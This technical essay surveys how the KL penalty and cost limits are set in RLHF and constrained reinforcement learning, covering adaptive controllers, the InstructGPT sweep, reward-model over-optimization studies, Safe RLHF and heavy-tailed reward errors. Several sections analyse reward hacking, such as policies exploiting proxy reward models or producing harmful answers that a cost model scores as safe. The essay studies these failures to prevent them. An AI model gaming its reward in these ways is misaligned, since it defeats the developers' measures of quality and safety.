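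They judge recovery by how quickly a policy gets back within its budget, how much reward it keeps while recovering and how often it violates the constraint. On navigation and running tasks, they report faster recovery and higher returns within the budget than with other multiplier and penalty methods. Their convergence guarantee is much weaker than these experimental results. The bound on the number of updates grows with the sixth power of the inverse of the permitted error, so halving that error multiplies the bound by 64.

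### The settings that remain

Adjustable multipliers remove the need to guess a final weight, but they have settings of their own. *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation of the widely used OmniSafe library, warns that the algorithms are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and step size. Values that are too large may lead to low reward, and values that are too small may let the policy violate the constraint. PID control replaces the step size with three gains. CSPO has a step size, an upper limit on the multiplier and α, and its software also has to smooth and clip the estimate of the steepness. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second network to produce a separate multiplier for each state, which adds that network's training settings.

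Kwon and colleagues still use a sweep of fixed weights to tune their adjustable multiplier. The sweep determines the multiplier's upper limit for each environment, and the step size is equal to that limit.

These settings seem easier to choose than a fixed weight. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, K_I could vary by a factor of about a thousand once there was a proportional term. A poor step size makes training slow or unstable, but the multiplier still moves in the right direction, whereas a poor fixed weight leads steadily to the wrong policy.

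Practitioners have to choose the cost budget themselves, which is not always easy. For the Hopper robot, Spoor and colleagues found that return rises steeply as the budget increases to about 25, more gently up to about 300, and then steeply again. A small change in a budget near 20 therefore affects return much more than the same change near 100. The best update rule also varied with the budget within a single task, so a rule tested at one budget may not be the best choice at another. Because individual runs can exceed a budget that the average meets, Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter budget than the one they need. Practitioners would then also have to choose how much stricter to make it.

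## Setting the KL weight in training from human feedback

Developers of language models have tuned the KL weight β in familiar ways, by sweeping fixed values and by adjusting it during training. But they have less basis for choosing a limit than researchers who train simulated robots, because people can understand a limit of 25 unsafe steps without knowing the algorithm, while few could say whether a KL divergence of 10 is too much.

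### Drift per update and total drift

Training from human feedback involves two KL divergences. The first compares the policy with its previous version and measures the size of a single update, while the second compares the policy with the reference policy and measures total drift. Policy gradient methods keep the first small because they estimate each update from text that the previous version wrote, and the estimate becomes unreliable once the policy has changed much. The limit of 0.01 in Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimization applies to the first divergence.

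Small updates can add up to a large drift. Suppose a policy chooses between two words with probability 0.5 each, and every update multiplies the odds of the first word by 1.22. The KL divergence between the policies before and after any single update is never above 0.005. After 11 updates, the first word has a probability of 0.9, and the divergence from the starting policy is 0.37, more than 70 times that of any single update.

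*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for robots and video games. PPO limits only the size of each update. Its usual form does this by clipping the objective, so that once an action's probability has moved by a set share, often 20%, in the direction the update favors, moving it further brings no gain. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that clipping has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty whose weight varies from sample to sample.

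Language-model training also adds a KL penalty on total drift from the reference policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on contractors' rankings of answers. OpenAI used PPO with a clipping limit of 20% for each update and a KL weight of β = 0.02.

### The best policy for a given weight

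For a single prompt, the KL-regularized objective is a sum over all possible answers y:

Σ π(y)·[R(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Its optimum has a simple form. Define a policy π* by

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β)/Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Putting this in place of R(y) in the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

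β·log Z − β·KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(R(y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Take two answers with rewards of 1 and 0 and equal probability under the reference policy:

| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Probability of the better answer | KL divergence from the reference |
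|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 62% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 0.69 |

Only the relative size of the reward and the weight matters, because the formula contains them only as the ratio R(y)/β. With rewards of 2 and 0 and β = 1, the better answer has an 88% probability, the same as with the original rewards and β = 0.5.

Ziegler and colleagues normalize the reward across all prompts. GRPO, a later policy gradient method, instead samples several answers to each prompt and divides their rewards by the standard deviation within the group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO usually adds the KL penalty to the loss separately instead of subtracting it from the reward, so the division doesn't change the penalty. Doubling all the rewards then has no effect, but the effective weight of the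 penalty differs between prompts. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 on one prompt and 1 on another, a given difference in reward counts ten times as much on the first prompt, as if β were ten times smaller there.

The table also shows a smoother response than the jump at λ = 1 in the two-action example. The penalized objective in that example was a straight line in the probability p of the costly action, so its maximum lay at one end. The KL divergence is curved, so a fixed KL weight can make a mixture of answers the unique optimum. If two answers start out equally likely and p is now the probability of the one with the higher reward, the slope of the divergence is log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The best p is where β times this slope equals the difference in reward, so every p between 0.5 and 1 is optimal for exactly one value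 of β.

### Rare answers and unfinished training

The best policy can be very sensitive to the KL weight β even when it changes smoothly. Suppose one answer has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of one in a million, and all other answers have a reward of 0. The best policy gives that answer about 2% of the time at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 0.07 and 99.8% at β = 0.05. This case is closer to real training than the one with two equally likely answers, because any particular answer of several sentences has a tiny probability.

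A rough calculation suggests that halving the KL weight β quadruples the drift from the reference policy. Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's answers follow a bell curve with variance 1. Reweighting the answers by exp(R/β) gives the best policy and shifts the curve up by 1/β. The best policy's KL divergence from the reference is then 1/(2β²), which is 3.1 at β = 0.4, 12.5 at β = 0.2 and 50 at β = 0.1. The calculation fails for small weights. At β = 0.02, it gives an average reward 50 standard deviations above the reference policy's, and no real set of scores follows a bell curve that far out.

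Actual runs also stop before they reach π*. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a known reward, the output of a classifier that rated text as positive or negative. They estimated the best possible reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(R/β). After two million training samples, the usual number in their main experiments, their policies still fell well short of this reward, but longer training closed most of the gap. They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, so a fixed weight does not determine how far a policy drifts in practice.

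### Adjusting the weight toward a target

Schulman and colleagues had already tried to avoid choosing a weight, though for the size of a single update. They argued that one value of β rarely suits different problems, or even the whole of one training run. In a variant of PPO without clipping, the user sets a target divergence for each update, and the software compares the measured divergence d with it:

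- If d is more than 1.5 times the target, β doubles.
- If d is less than the target divided by 1.5, β halves.
- Otherwise β stays the same.

With a target of 0.01 and β = 1, an update with a divergence of 0.02 raises β to 2. A divergence of 0.012 on the next update leaves β at 2, and a divergence of 0.006 then returns it to 1. Like Bean and Hadj-Alouane's 1992 rule for genetic algorithms, this rule multiplies and divides by fixed factors. Schulman and colleagues chose the factors by rule of thumb and found that neither the factors nor the starting value of β mattered much. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) still uses the rule, with a target of 0.02 and β kept between 0.01 and 5.

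The experiment in "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" gives only mild support for adjusting the KL weight during training. It used seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The adjustable weight averaged between 0.68 and 0.74, depending on the KL target. Fixed weights of 1, 3 and 10 averaged 0.71, 0.72 and 0.69, so a tenfold change in the weight made little difference to the average, although it may have mattered on individual tasks. Clipping instead of using a penalty had the highest average, at 0.82, and training with neither averaged −0.39.

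For total drift, Ziegler and colleagues used a gentler rule:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β·(1 + 0.1·e)

Suppose the target is 10 and β is 0.1. A measured divergence of 11 gives e = 0.1 and raises β by 1%, to 0.101. A divergence of 15 would give e = 0.5, but the limit reduces this to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, to 0.102. At that rate β takes 35 steps to double, whereas Schulman and colleagues' rule doubles it in one. The slower pace makes sense for total drift from the reference, because a larger weight can shrink the next update but needs many updates to pull the policy back.

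In the terms of the previous section, this rule is closer to integral control, although Ziegler and colleagues call it a proportional controller. Each step adds a small multiple of the current error to the logarithm of β, so β reflects the running total of past errors, as the multiplier does in dual ascent. Endless oscillation is probably less of a danger here, because even a fixed β pulls the policy toward π*.

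Later projects have varied the formula. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power-converter circuits, multiplies β by exp(α·(KL − target)), where α sets the speed of adjustment. *Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about images and videos with tools such as zooming and text recognition. It uses a full PID controller to hold the average KL divergence per token near 0.15.

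Pixelis also keeps learning after this training, using a slow-moving average of its own recent versions as the reference policy. The permitted divergence of 0.10 to 0.20 then limits how fast the model drifts, but not how far it can eventually drift. When Zhou removed the safeguards, the divergence rose above 0.4 and accuracy collapsed. This test compared safeguards with no safeguards, so it is not evidence that PID control works better than a simpler rule.

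Adjusting the KL weight automatically may still require a search for its starting value. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control but still searched for the best initial β between 0.2 and 0.4. It also discarded every run that ended with a KL divergence above 20, because in the researchers' experience larger values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

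### The InstructGPT sweep

To choose a fixed KL weight β for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained models with different values and had labelers rate the answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The best ratings came at about 0.01 to 0.02. A weight of 2, about a hundred times too large, did about as poorly as no penalty. These results give no reason to expect the same optimum with another reward model.

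A KL weight that works well on one task may work poorly on another. In *Where to Look* (2026), a model has to move through a scene until it reaches a given viewpoint. It succeeded 24.8% of the time before reinforcement learning, 15.0% after training with β = 0.05, and 9.4% after training with β = 0.01, which is close to the best value in the InstructGPT sweep. Performance fell even with the larger weight, so a badly chosen β was not the only problem.

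Training from human feedback had made Ouyang and colleagues' model worse at some standard tests, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. They also tried to use β to prevent this, since a larger KL weight should have helped if the declines came from the model moving too far from the original GPT-3. Using GPT-3 as the reference policy, they raised β in steps up to 2.0, a hundred times their default, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The reward fell sharply, and the test scores did not fully recover.

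Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training worked better. The pretraining text needed its own weight, but this was easier to set. A value of 27.8 suited models from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, and human ratings hardly depended on the exact value. One likely reason mixing worked better is that the KL penalty covers only the policy's answers to the training prompts, so it gives little direct protection to abilities that those prompts don't exercise. If so, a small KL divergence is a poor measure of whether the model has kept its original abilities, and changing β can't correct that.

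### Weights for each stage and each example

Some researchers vary β on a schedule. *OThink-MR1* (2025), which trains models to reason about images, starts with a small weight and raises it during training. According to the paper, a large weight restricts exploration early on, and a small one makes training unstable later. Joines and Houck raised their penalty weight for a similar purpose, but *OThink-MR1* credits the ε-greedy strategy of reinforcement learning, in which a program sometimes takes random actions to explore.

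Raising the penalty in an evolutionary algorithm moves the population toward the feasible region, where the solution lies, whereas raising β moves the policy back toward the model it started from. If training continued at the final weight long enough to reach π*, the earlier weights would not affect the result, because the objective has only one optimum. The schedule can affect the result only if training stops early or the network gets stuck.

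The weight can also vary between examples. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trains a model to locate items on a computer screen, scales β in proportion to each answer's reward, so an answer with the maximum reward of 2 gets the full penalty and one with a reward of 1 gets half. It reports a 1.8% gain over the best fixed weight.

A more elaborate method comes from Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for π* in reverse. If the current policy were already optimal for some reward, the difference in reward between the chosen and the rejected answer would be

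β·[log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]

The unknown Z cancels out because it is the same for both answers. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict people's choices. It still needs a value of β, normally the same for every pair.

Lee and colleagues' version checks, for each pair, whether a slightly different β would separate the two answers more clearly. Training a new model for each β would take far too much computation, but the policy for a nearby β can be estimated from the closed form. For the best policy, log π*(y) equals log π_ref(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant. Dividing β by 1 + ε therefore gives a policy whose log-probabilities are, up to a constant, (1 + ε) times those of the current policy minus ε times those of the reference. The software approximates this by applying the formula token by token to outputs that DPO already computes.

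If a lower weight would separate the pair more clearly and a higher one less clearly, the pair gets β/(1 + ε). If the reverse is true, it gets β/(1 − ε), and otherwise it keeps β. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, these weights are about 0.091, 0.111 and 0.1. The average weight over the batch becomes the starting β for the next batch, so β can change a lot during training.

Lee and colleagues report better results on chatbot benchmarks than most other DPO variants, including one that relaxes the KL penalty for whole batches and one that relaxes it by updating the reference policy. The user still chooses ε and the initial β. The rule's criterion for a weight is also how clearly the model separates answers that people have already ranked, which is not the same as the quality of its new answers.

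### A prior or a constraint

These methods differ in the purpose of the KL term. Lee and colleagues treat the KL penalty as a relaxed constraint, with β as the Lagrange multiplier for a limit on drift. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) also treats the term as a constraint, which requires the KL divergence to stay below a threshold δ.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives another account, in which π* is an updated belief about what the model should write. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the probability of each possibility before seeing the evidence, and multiplies it by the strength of the evidence. In the formula for π*, the reference policy is the prior and exp(R(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence that y is a good answer. Maximizing the training objective brings the policy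 as close to π* as possible, because the objective equals a constant minus β·KL(π, π*).

They first argue that, without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward gives only the highest-scoring answer, even if many others are almost as good and the reward matches human preferences perfectly. Deb's genetic algorithm also lost its variety on the welded beam problem, but that was a failure of the search. Here, the collapse is the correct solution to the stated problem, and a better optimizer would only reach it sooner. The Bayesian account makes the KL term part of the goal because a language model is supposed to produce a range of text.

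Mathematically, the two accounts describe the same policies. Any policy with a higher reward than π* must also have a larger KL divergence, because otherwise it would score higher than π* on the objective. Each β therefore corresponds to a limit δ on the KL divergence. In the example with two answers, β = 1 and a limit of 0.11 both lead to the policy that gives the better answer 73% of the time.

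A poorly chosen KL weight is harder to detect than a poorly chosen penalty weight on a design constraint. If the penalty weight for a beam is too low, the finished design breaks the building code, and the engineer can see it. The KL weight β has no constraint to check against. Each value of β defines a different optimal policy π*, which is close to the reference policy when β is very large and collapses onto the highest-reward outputs when β is near zero. A run can reach its π*, and so fully optimize its objective, even if β was a poor choice. Users therefore have to judge β by evidence from outside the objective, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they asked labelers to evaluate outputs.

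The Bayesian account needs no KL weight when the requirement is a hard constraint. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never curse. The target distribution is the reference policy with the probability of every answer that contains a curse set to zero and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. The simplest way to sample from it is to draw answers from the reference policy and discard them until one is acceptable. Evolutionary algorithms use the same method when they reject infeasible candidates. It is practical here because an ordinary language model already produces plenty of acceptable text.

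Setting a KL target instead of β makes runs with different seeds easier to compare, and if someone doubles the reward scale, the controller can double β to compensate. But developers still have to choose the target. Ziegler and colleagues used a KL divergence of 6 for vividly descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. At 10, the policy's answers are typically about 22,000 times as probable as they were under the reference policy. This is a factor of about 1.5 per token over the 24 tokens that their models wrote, but it would be only 1.02 per token in an answer of 500 tokens. The same target therefore permits very different changes to short and long answers, and KL divergence doesn't measure whether the text is good.

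The Bayesian reading at least gives β a meaning, which is how much to trust the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong KL penalty as a modest update on the evidence and a weak one as treating the evidence as almost certain. In Ziegler and colleagues' reward model, a score difference of 1 before normalization means that labelers choose the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as often as the other. At β = 1, a policy that started with equal probabilities would favor the higher-scoring answer by the same ratio. At β = 0.1, the ratio would be about 22,000, which is as strong as the evidence from ten independent judgments of that kind. Taken literally, the small weights common in practice imply great confidence in the reward model.

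That interpretation still doesn't determine the KL weight, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers "limited guidance" on such settings. They also mention that reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which their account had not explained. The bell-curve calculation above gives the same relation between the best policies for different values of β, but the observation comes from policies partway through training, so the calculation is at most part of an explanation.

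*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) notes that developers still usually set the KL weight, β, by rule of thumb or by search. It proposes choosing the β that gives the most reward per unit of statistical distinguishability, a measure of how easily an observer could tell the trained model from the original. In tests with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, this gave a competitive balance between learning a new task and retaining old abilities. The criterion lets developers calculate β instead of searching for it, but it only suits those who agree that reward should be weighed against distinguishability from the original model.

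## Constraints when the reward model is wrong

Michalewicz's test problems had objectives that were correct even for infeasible points. The infeasible point in test case 2 has an objective value of 2,100, and the cost formula for a welded beam still holds if the beam would buckle. Only the constraints needed enforcing, and a program could check them for any candidate.

A reward model is reliable only near its training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) points out that once the policy has changed, the reward model may have to score answers from outside that data. In the metal part example, this would be like a price list that mistakenly shows a thickness of 7 as free. A part that thick is legal, so a penalty on thin parts, however large, would not keep the search away from it.

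No formula gives the point at which a reward model stops being reliable. Training past that point leads to over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality, judged by a better measure, falls.

### Measuring over-optimization with a gold model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every stage of many runs would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

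They optimized using either PPO or best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of the selected answers' distribution from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

With both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curves are

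best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)

PPO: R = d·(α − β·log d)

R is the gold score, which starts at zero, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the KL weight). The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β·d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence of 7.4, with a gold score of 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to a KL divergence of 20, with a gold score of 1.79. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore nearly triple the best KL divergence, so a KL target that suited one reward model may be far from the best one for another.

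The researchers chose these formulas by trying several, so the formulas describe the data without explaining it. The PPO curve can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. But the researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

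One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Among 30,000, the highest was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55, so the gold model also scored a wrong answer above the right one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out errors of this kind, where the labels themselves differ from what people want.

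Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to answers outside the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping. Random error alone doesn't explain the decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise were normally distributed with the same variance, the gold score would rise on average by half as much as the proxy score.

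### The KL penalty as early stopping

Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight. At a given KL divergence, a penalized policy had a higher proxy score than an unpenalized one, but the same gold score. The penalty only made the policy's drift level off sooner, so they call its effect on the gold score "akin to early stopping".

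Without a penalty, a beam-design search moves toward cheap beams that would collapse, and stopping it early is unlikely to produce the best legal beam. In the language-model experiment, by contrast, unpenalized training passed through policies as good as any that the penalty produced. A single run without a penalty therefore traces the whole curve, while a sweep of KL weights needs a run for each value. Choosing when to stop or which KL weight to use still requires the gold score.

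*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* cites this work for the claim that the KL term alone has "proven inadequate to prevent reward hacking". The claim is a little too strong, because a penalty can hold the policy near the peak if the developer knows where the peak is.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, most of which they left at their defaults. PPO's clipping also slows the drift from the original policy, and they could not explain why it seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty. All their experiments used the InstructGPT setting, except for some on a question-answering task that gave visually similar results.

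They also caution against comparing KL divergences between methods. PPO used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, presumably because some of its changes to the policy were unrelated to the reward. Conversely, a small, well-targeted change could greatly alter behavior while staying within a small KL limit.

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy drifts and retrain the reward model. If α and β stay the same and distances add across rounds, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds adds β·d·log k to the final gold score. This prediction was derived from the fitted curve but not tested in the same study. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reuses the gold-model method to study another remedy, combining several reward models.

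### How much drift the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model, in which the true rewards of all possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The average gain over the original policy is then at most

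σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The formula combines two limits on the gain. First, a policy with a KL divergence of K can raise the average of a bell curve by at most σ·√(2K), which agrees with the calculation in the previous section. Second, the amount of data limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of which suit the prompt, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ·√(2·log N) above the mean. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), raising it further can't increase the gain.

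Extra data raises this ceiling slowly. With p = 1, it is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%.

The researchers tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold score at each value. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results confirm that returns diminish sharply, but they can't distinguish √(log M) from log M for that proxy. With the two larger proxies and noise-free labels, √(log M) fit significantly better.

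The formula is incomplete as a rule for setting a KL target. It implies that the target should rise by about 0.7 each time the data doubles, but the starting point depends on p, which nobody knows for real prompts. The formula also explains the ceiling better than the decline, because the proof uses a proxy equal to the expected true reward given the data, and with such a proxy extra drift neither helps nor hurts. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighted samples from the original policy, and Aouad and colleagues leave trained policies and human preferences to future work.

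### Capping each reward at its proxy point

Developers often combine several reward models, each for one aspect of quality. Each model has its own flaws, so *The Perfect Blend* describes a single stopping point for all of them as impractical.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) instead gave each reward its own limit. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the model's wording matched the real next line. The other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used the average of several other measures of wording and variety as the measure of true quality, so no people judged these results either.

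The researchers call the value at which a reward stops predicting quality its proxy point. To find these points, they did ten training runs in total, each using one reward and no KL penalty, and continued each run past its peak quality. They then fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards. Because the rewards are correlated, the highest point of the surface was not at the two values they had found separately.

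The paper's most successful method reverses the usual roles of reward and KL divergence by minimizing the KL divergence while constraining each reward to equal its proxy point. Each reward has a Lagrange multiplier, which can become negative, so training pushes a reward back down if it overshoots. A version that only required each reward to reach its proxy point did almost as well, though the intent reward kept rising past that point. A third version maximized the rewards with the proxy points as upper limits and did worse, probably because training was less stable.

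The comparison with ordinary PPO was fair in one important respect, because PPO also got ten preliminary runs to find its best fixed reward weights. The two best constrained methods still reached higher quality. When the researchers trained for three times as long, the constrained policy held up better than the PPO policy, whose weights suited only the original training time.

The thresholds still had to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner, and setting them 10% too high led to over-optimization. Using the two proxy points measured separately also gave worse results than using those measured jointly. A threshold tolerates no more error than a penalty weight, but the developer can find it by measurement.

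To find the thresholds with less computation, Moskovitz and colleagues tried adjusting them during a single run. Whenever the policy reaches the current thresholds, the search measures quality, then moves toward the thresholds that produced better results. The run took 256,000 steps, twice the usual length, but it replaced the ten preliminary runs and performed well. The researchers caution that the range of usable thresholds was small, so the initial guesses may already have included a good pair.

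All of these methods need some access to the true measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the approach to a single language-model reward, and also finds the proxy point by training without a penalty and checking the results against a gold model. A developer who has done this for one reward already knows when to stop training, so the constraints seem more useful with several rewards.

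### A separate cost model for harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used a constraint to keep a chatbot from giving harmful answers while it learned to be more helpful. These aims can conflict, since refusing a dangerous request is safe but unhelpful. Crowdworkers therefore ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% when they gave one overall ranking.

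The workers also labeled each answer as safe or unsafe, after considering 14 categories of harm. The cost model learned from both these labels and the harmlessness rankings. Rankings alone only show which of two answers is more harmful, but the labels set a zero point, with harmful answers above it and harmless ones below. The threshold therefore came from the labels and required no search over training runs, but people had to judge the safety of every answer in the data.

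Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

E[C(y)] + d ≤ 0

C(y) is the cost of answer y, and d is a setting that controls how likely harmful answers are. As with a robot's cost budget, a few answers can exceed the limit if the average stays within it.

A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also handle images, updates it by

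log(new λ) = log λ + α·λ·J_C

where α is a step size and J_C is a moving average of the cost. With α = 0.1 and J_C = 0.5, a multiplier of 1 rises to 1.05, but a multiplier of 10 rises to 16.5. Unlike ordinary dual ascent, this rule takes larger steps when λ is already large, and λ never reaches zero. The software then divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so λ = 9 gives the cost 90% of the weight. The KL penalty remains, as part of both the reward and the cost.

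Dai and colleagues compared their multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favored helpfulness too much, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 favored harmlessness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still improved the model less than the multiplier did. The weights tested around the best values are close together, so a better fixed weight probably would not change the result much. But GPT-4 judged the models, and the comparison covers only the first of three rounds of training.

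Over the three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. In each round the researchers also collected new labels and retrained the reward and cost models, and from the second round they added prompts that had provoked harmful answers, so these improvements aren't due to the multiplier alone.

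The new labels probably matter because the cost model is also a learned estimate. It separated safe from unsafe answers with 95.6% accuracy in the first round but only about 85% in the next two. A policy can meet the limit on estimated cost by giving harmful answers that the cost model classifies as safe. Raising λ would then make the problem worse by rewarding those answers more strongly.

Later methods mostly change the form of the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which should help with the exceptions that a limit on the average allows. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem by supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against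 cost during generation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. However, changing the constraint doesn't by itself correct a cost model that scores harmful answers as safe.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that for some reward errors no KL weight is large enough. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. The outcome depends on how rare extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0.

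Suppose a policy makes rewards above some high level t more common, so that they occur in a share 10/t of its answers, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average reward rises by 10 or more, whatever the level. If rewards above t had probability P(t) before, the KL divergence is about

(10/t)·log((10/t)/P(t))

The table gives the divergence for a heavy tail, P(t) = 1/t³, and for an exponential one, P(t) = e^(−t), which is not heavy.

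| Level t | Share of answers above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The divergence stays near 10 with the exponential tail, because the rarer answers have to become so much more probable, but it shrinks toward zero with the heavy tail. Even at a KL weight of 100, the policy in the last row loses only 0.03 points to the penalty while gaining at least 10. If the extreme rewards are errors, that gain is worthless, because 99.999% of the answers are only as good as before. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

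The closed form for the best policy also fails if the reward is heavy-tailed, because its normalizing constant Z, the average of exp(R/β) under the reference policy, is then infinite for every β.

This part of the argument doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value, but it proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They consider failure more likely when the software holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, because the policy can gain reward by making rare errors more extreme while its ordinary answers get worse.

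The conclusion is more favorable for light tails. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, lowering the KL weight toward zero makes the true value of the best policy rise without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chatbot roughly followed a bell curve, but its scores for random token strings were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extreme scores, but the best one scored only about 1.9 points above the chatbot's average and was extraordinarily improbable. Using it in 1% of answers would add about 0.02 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13. They could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, so heavy tails remain possible, and other reward models may differ.

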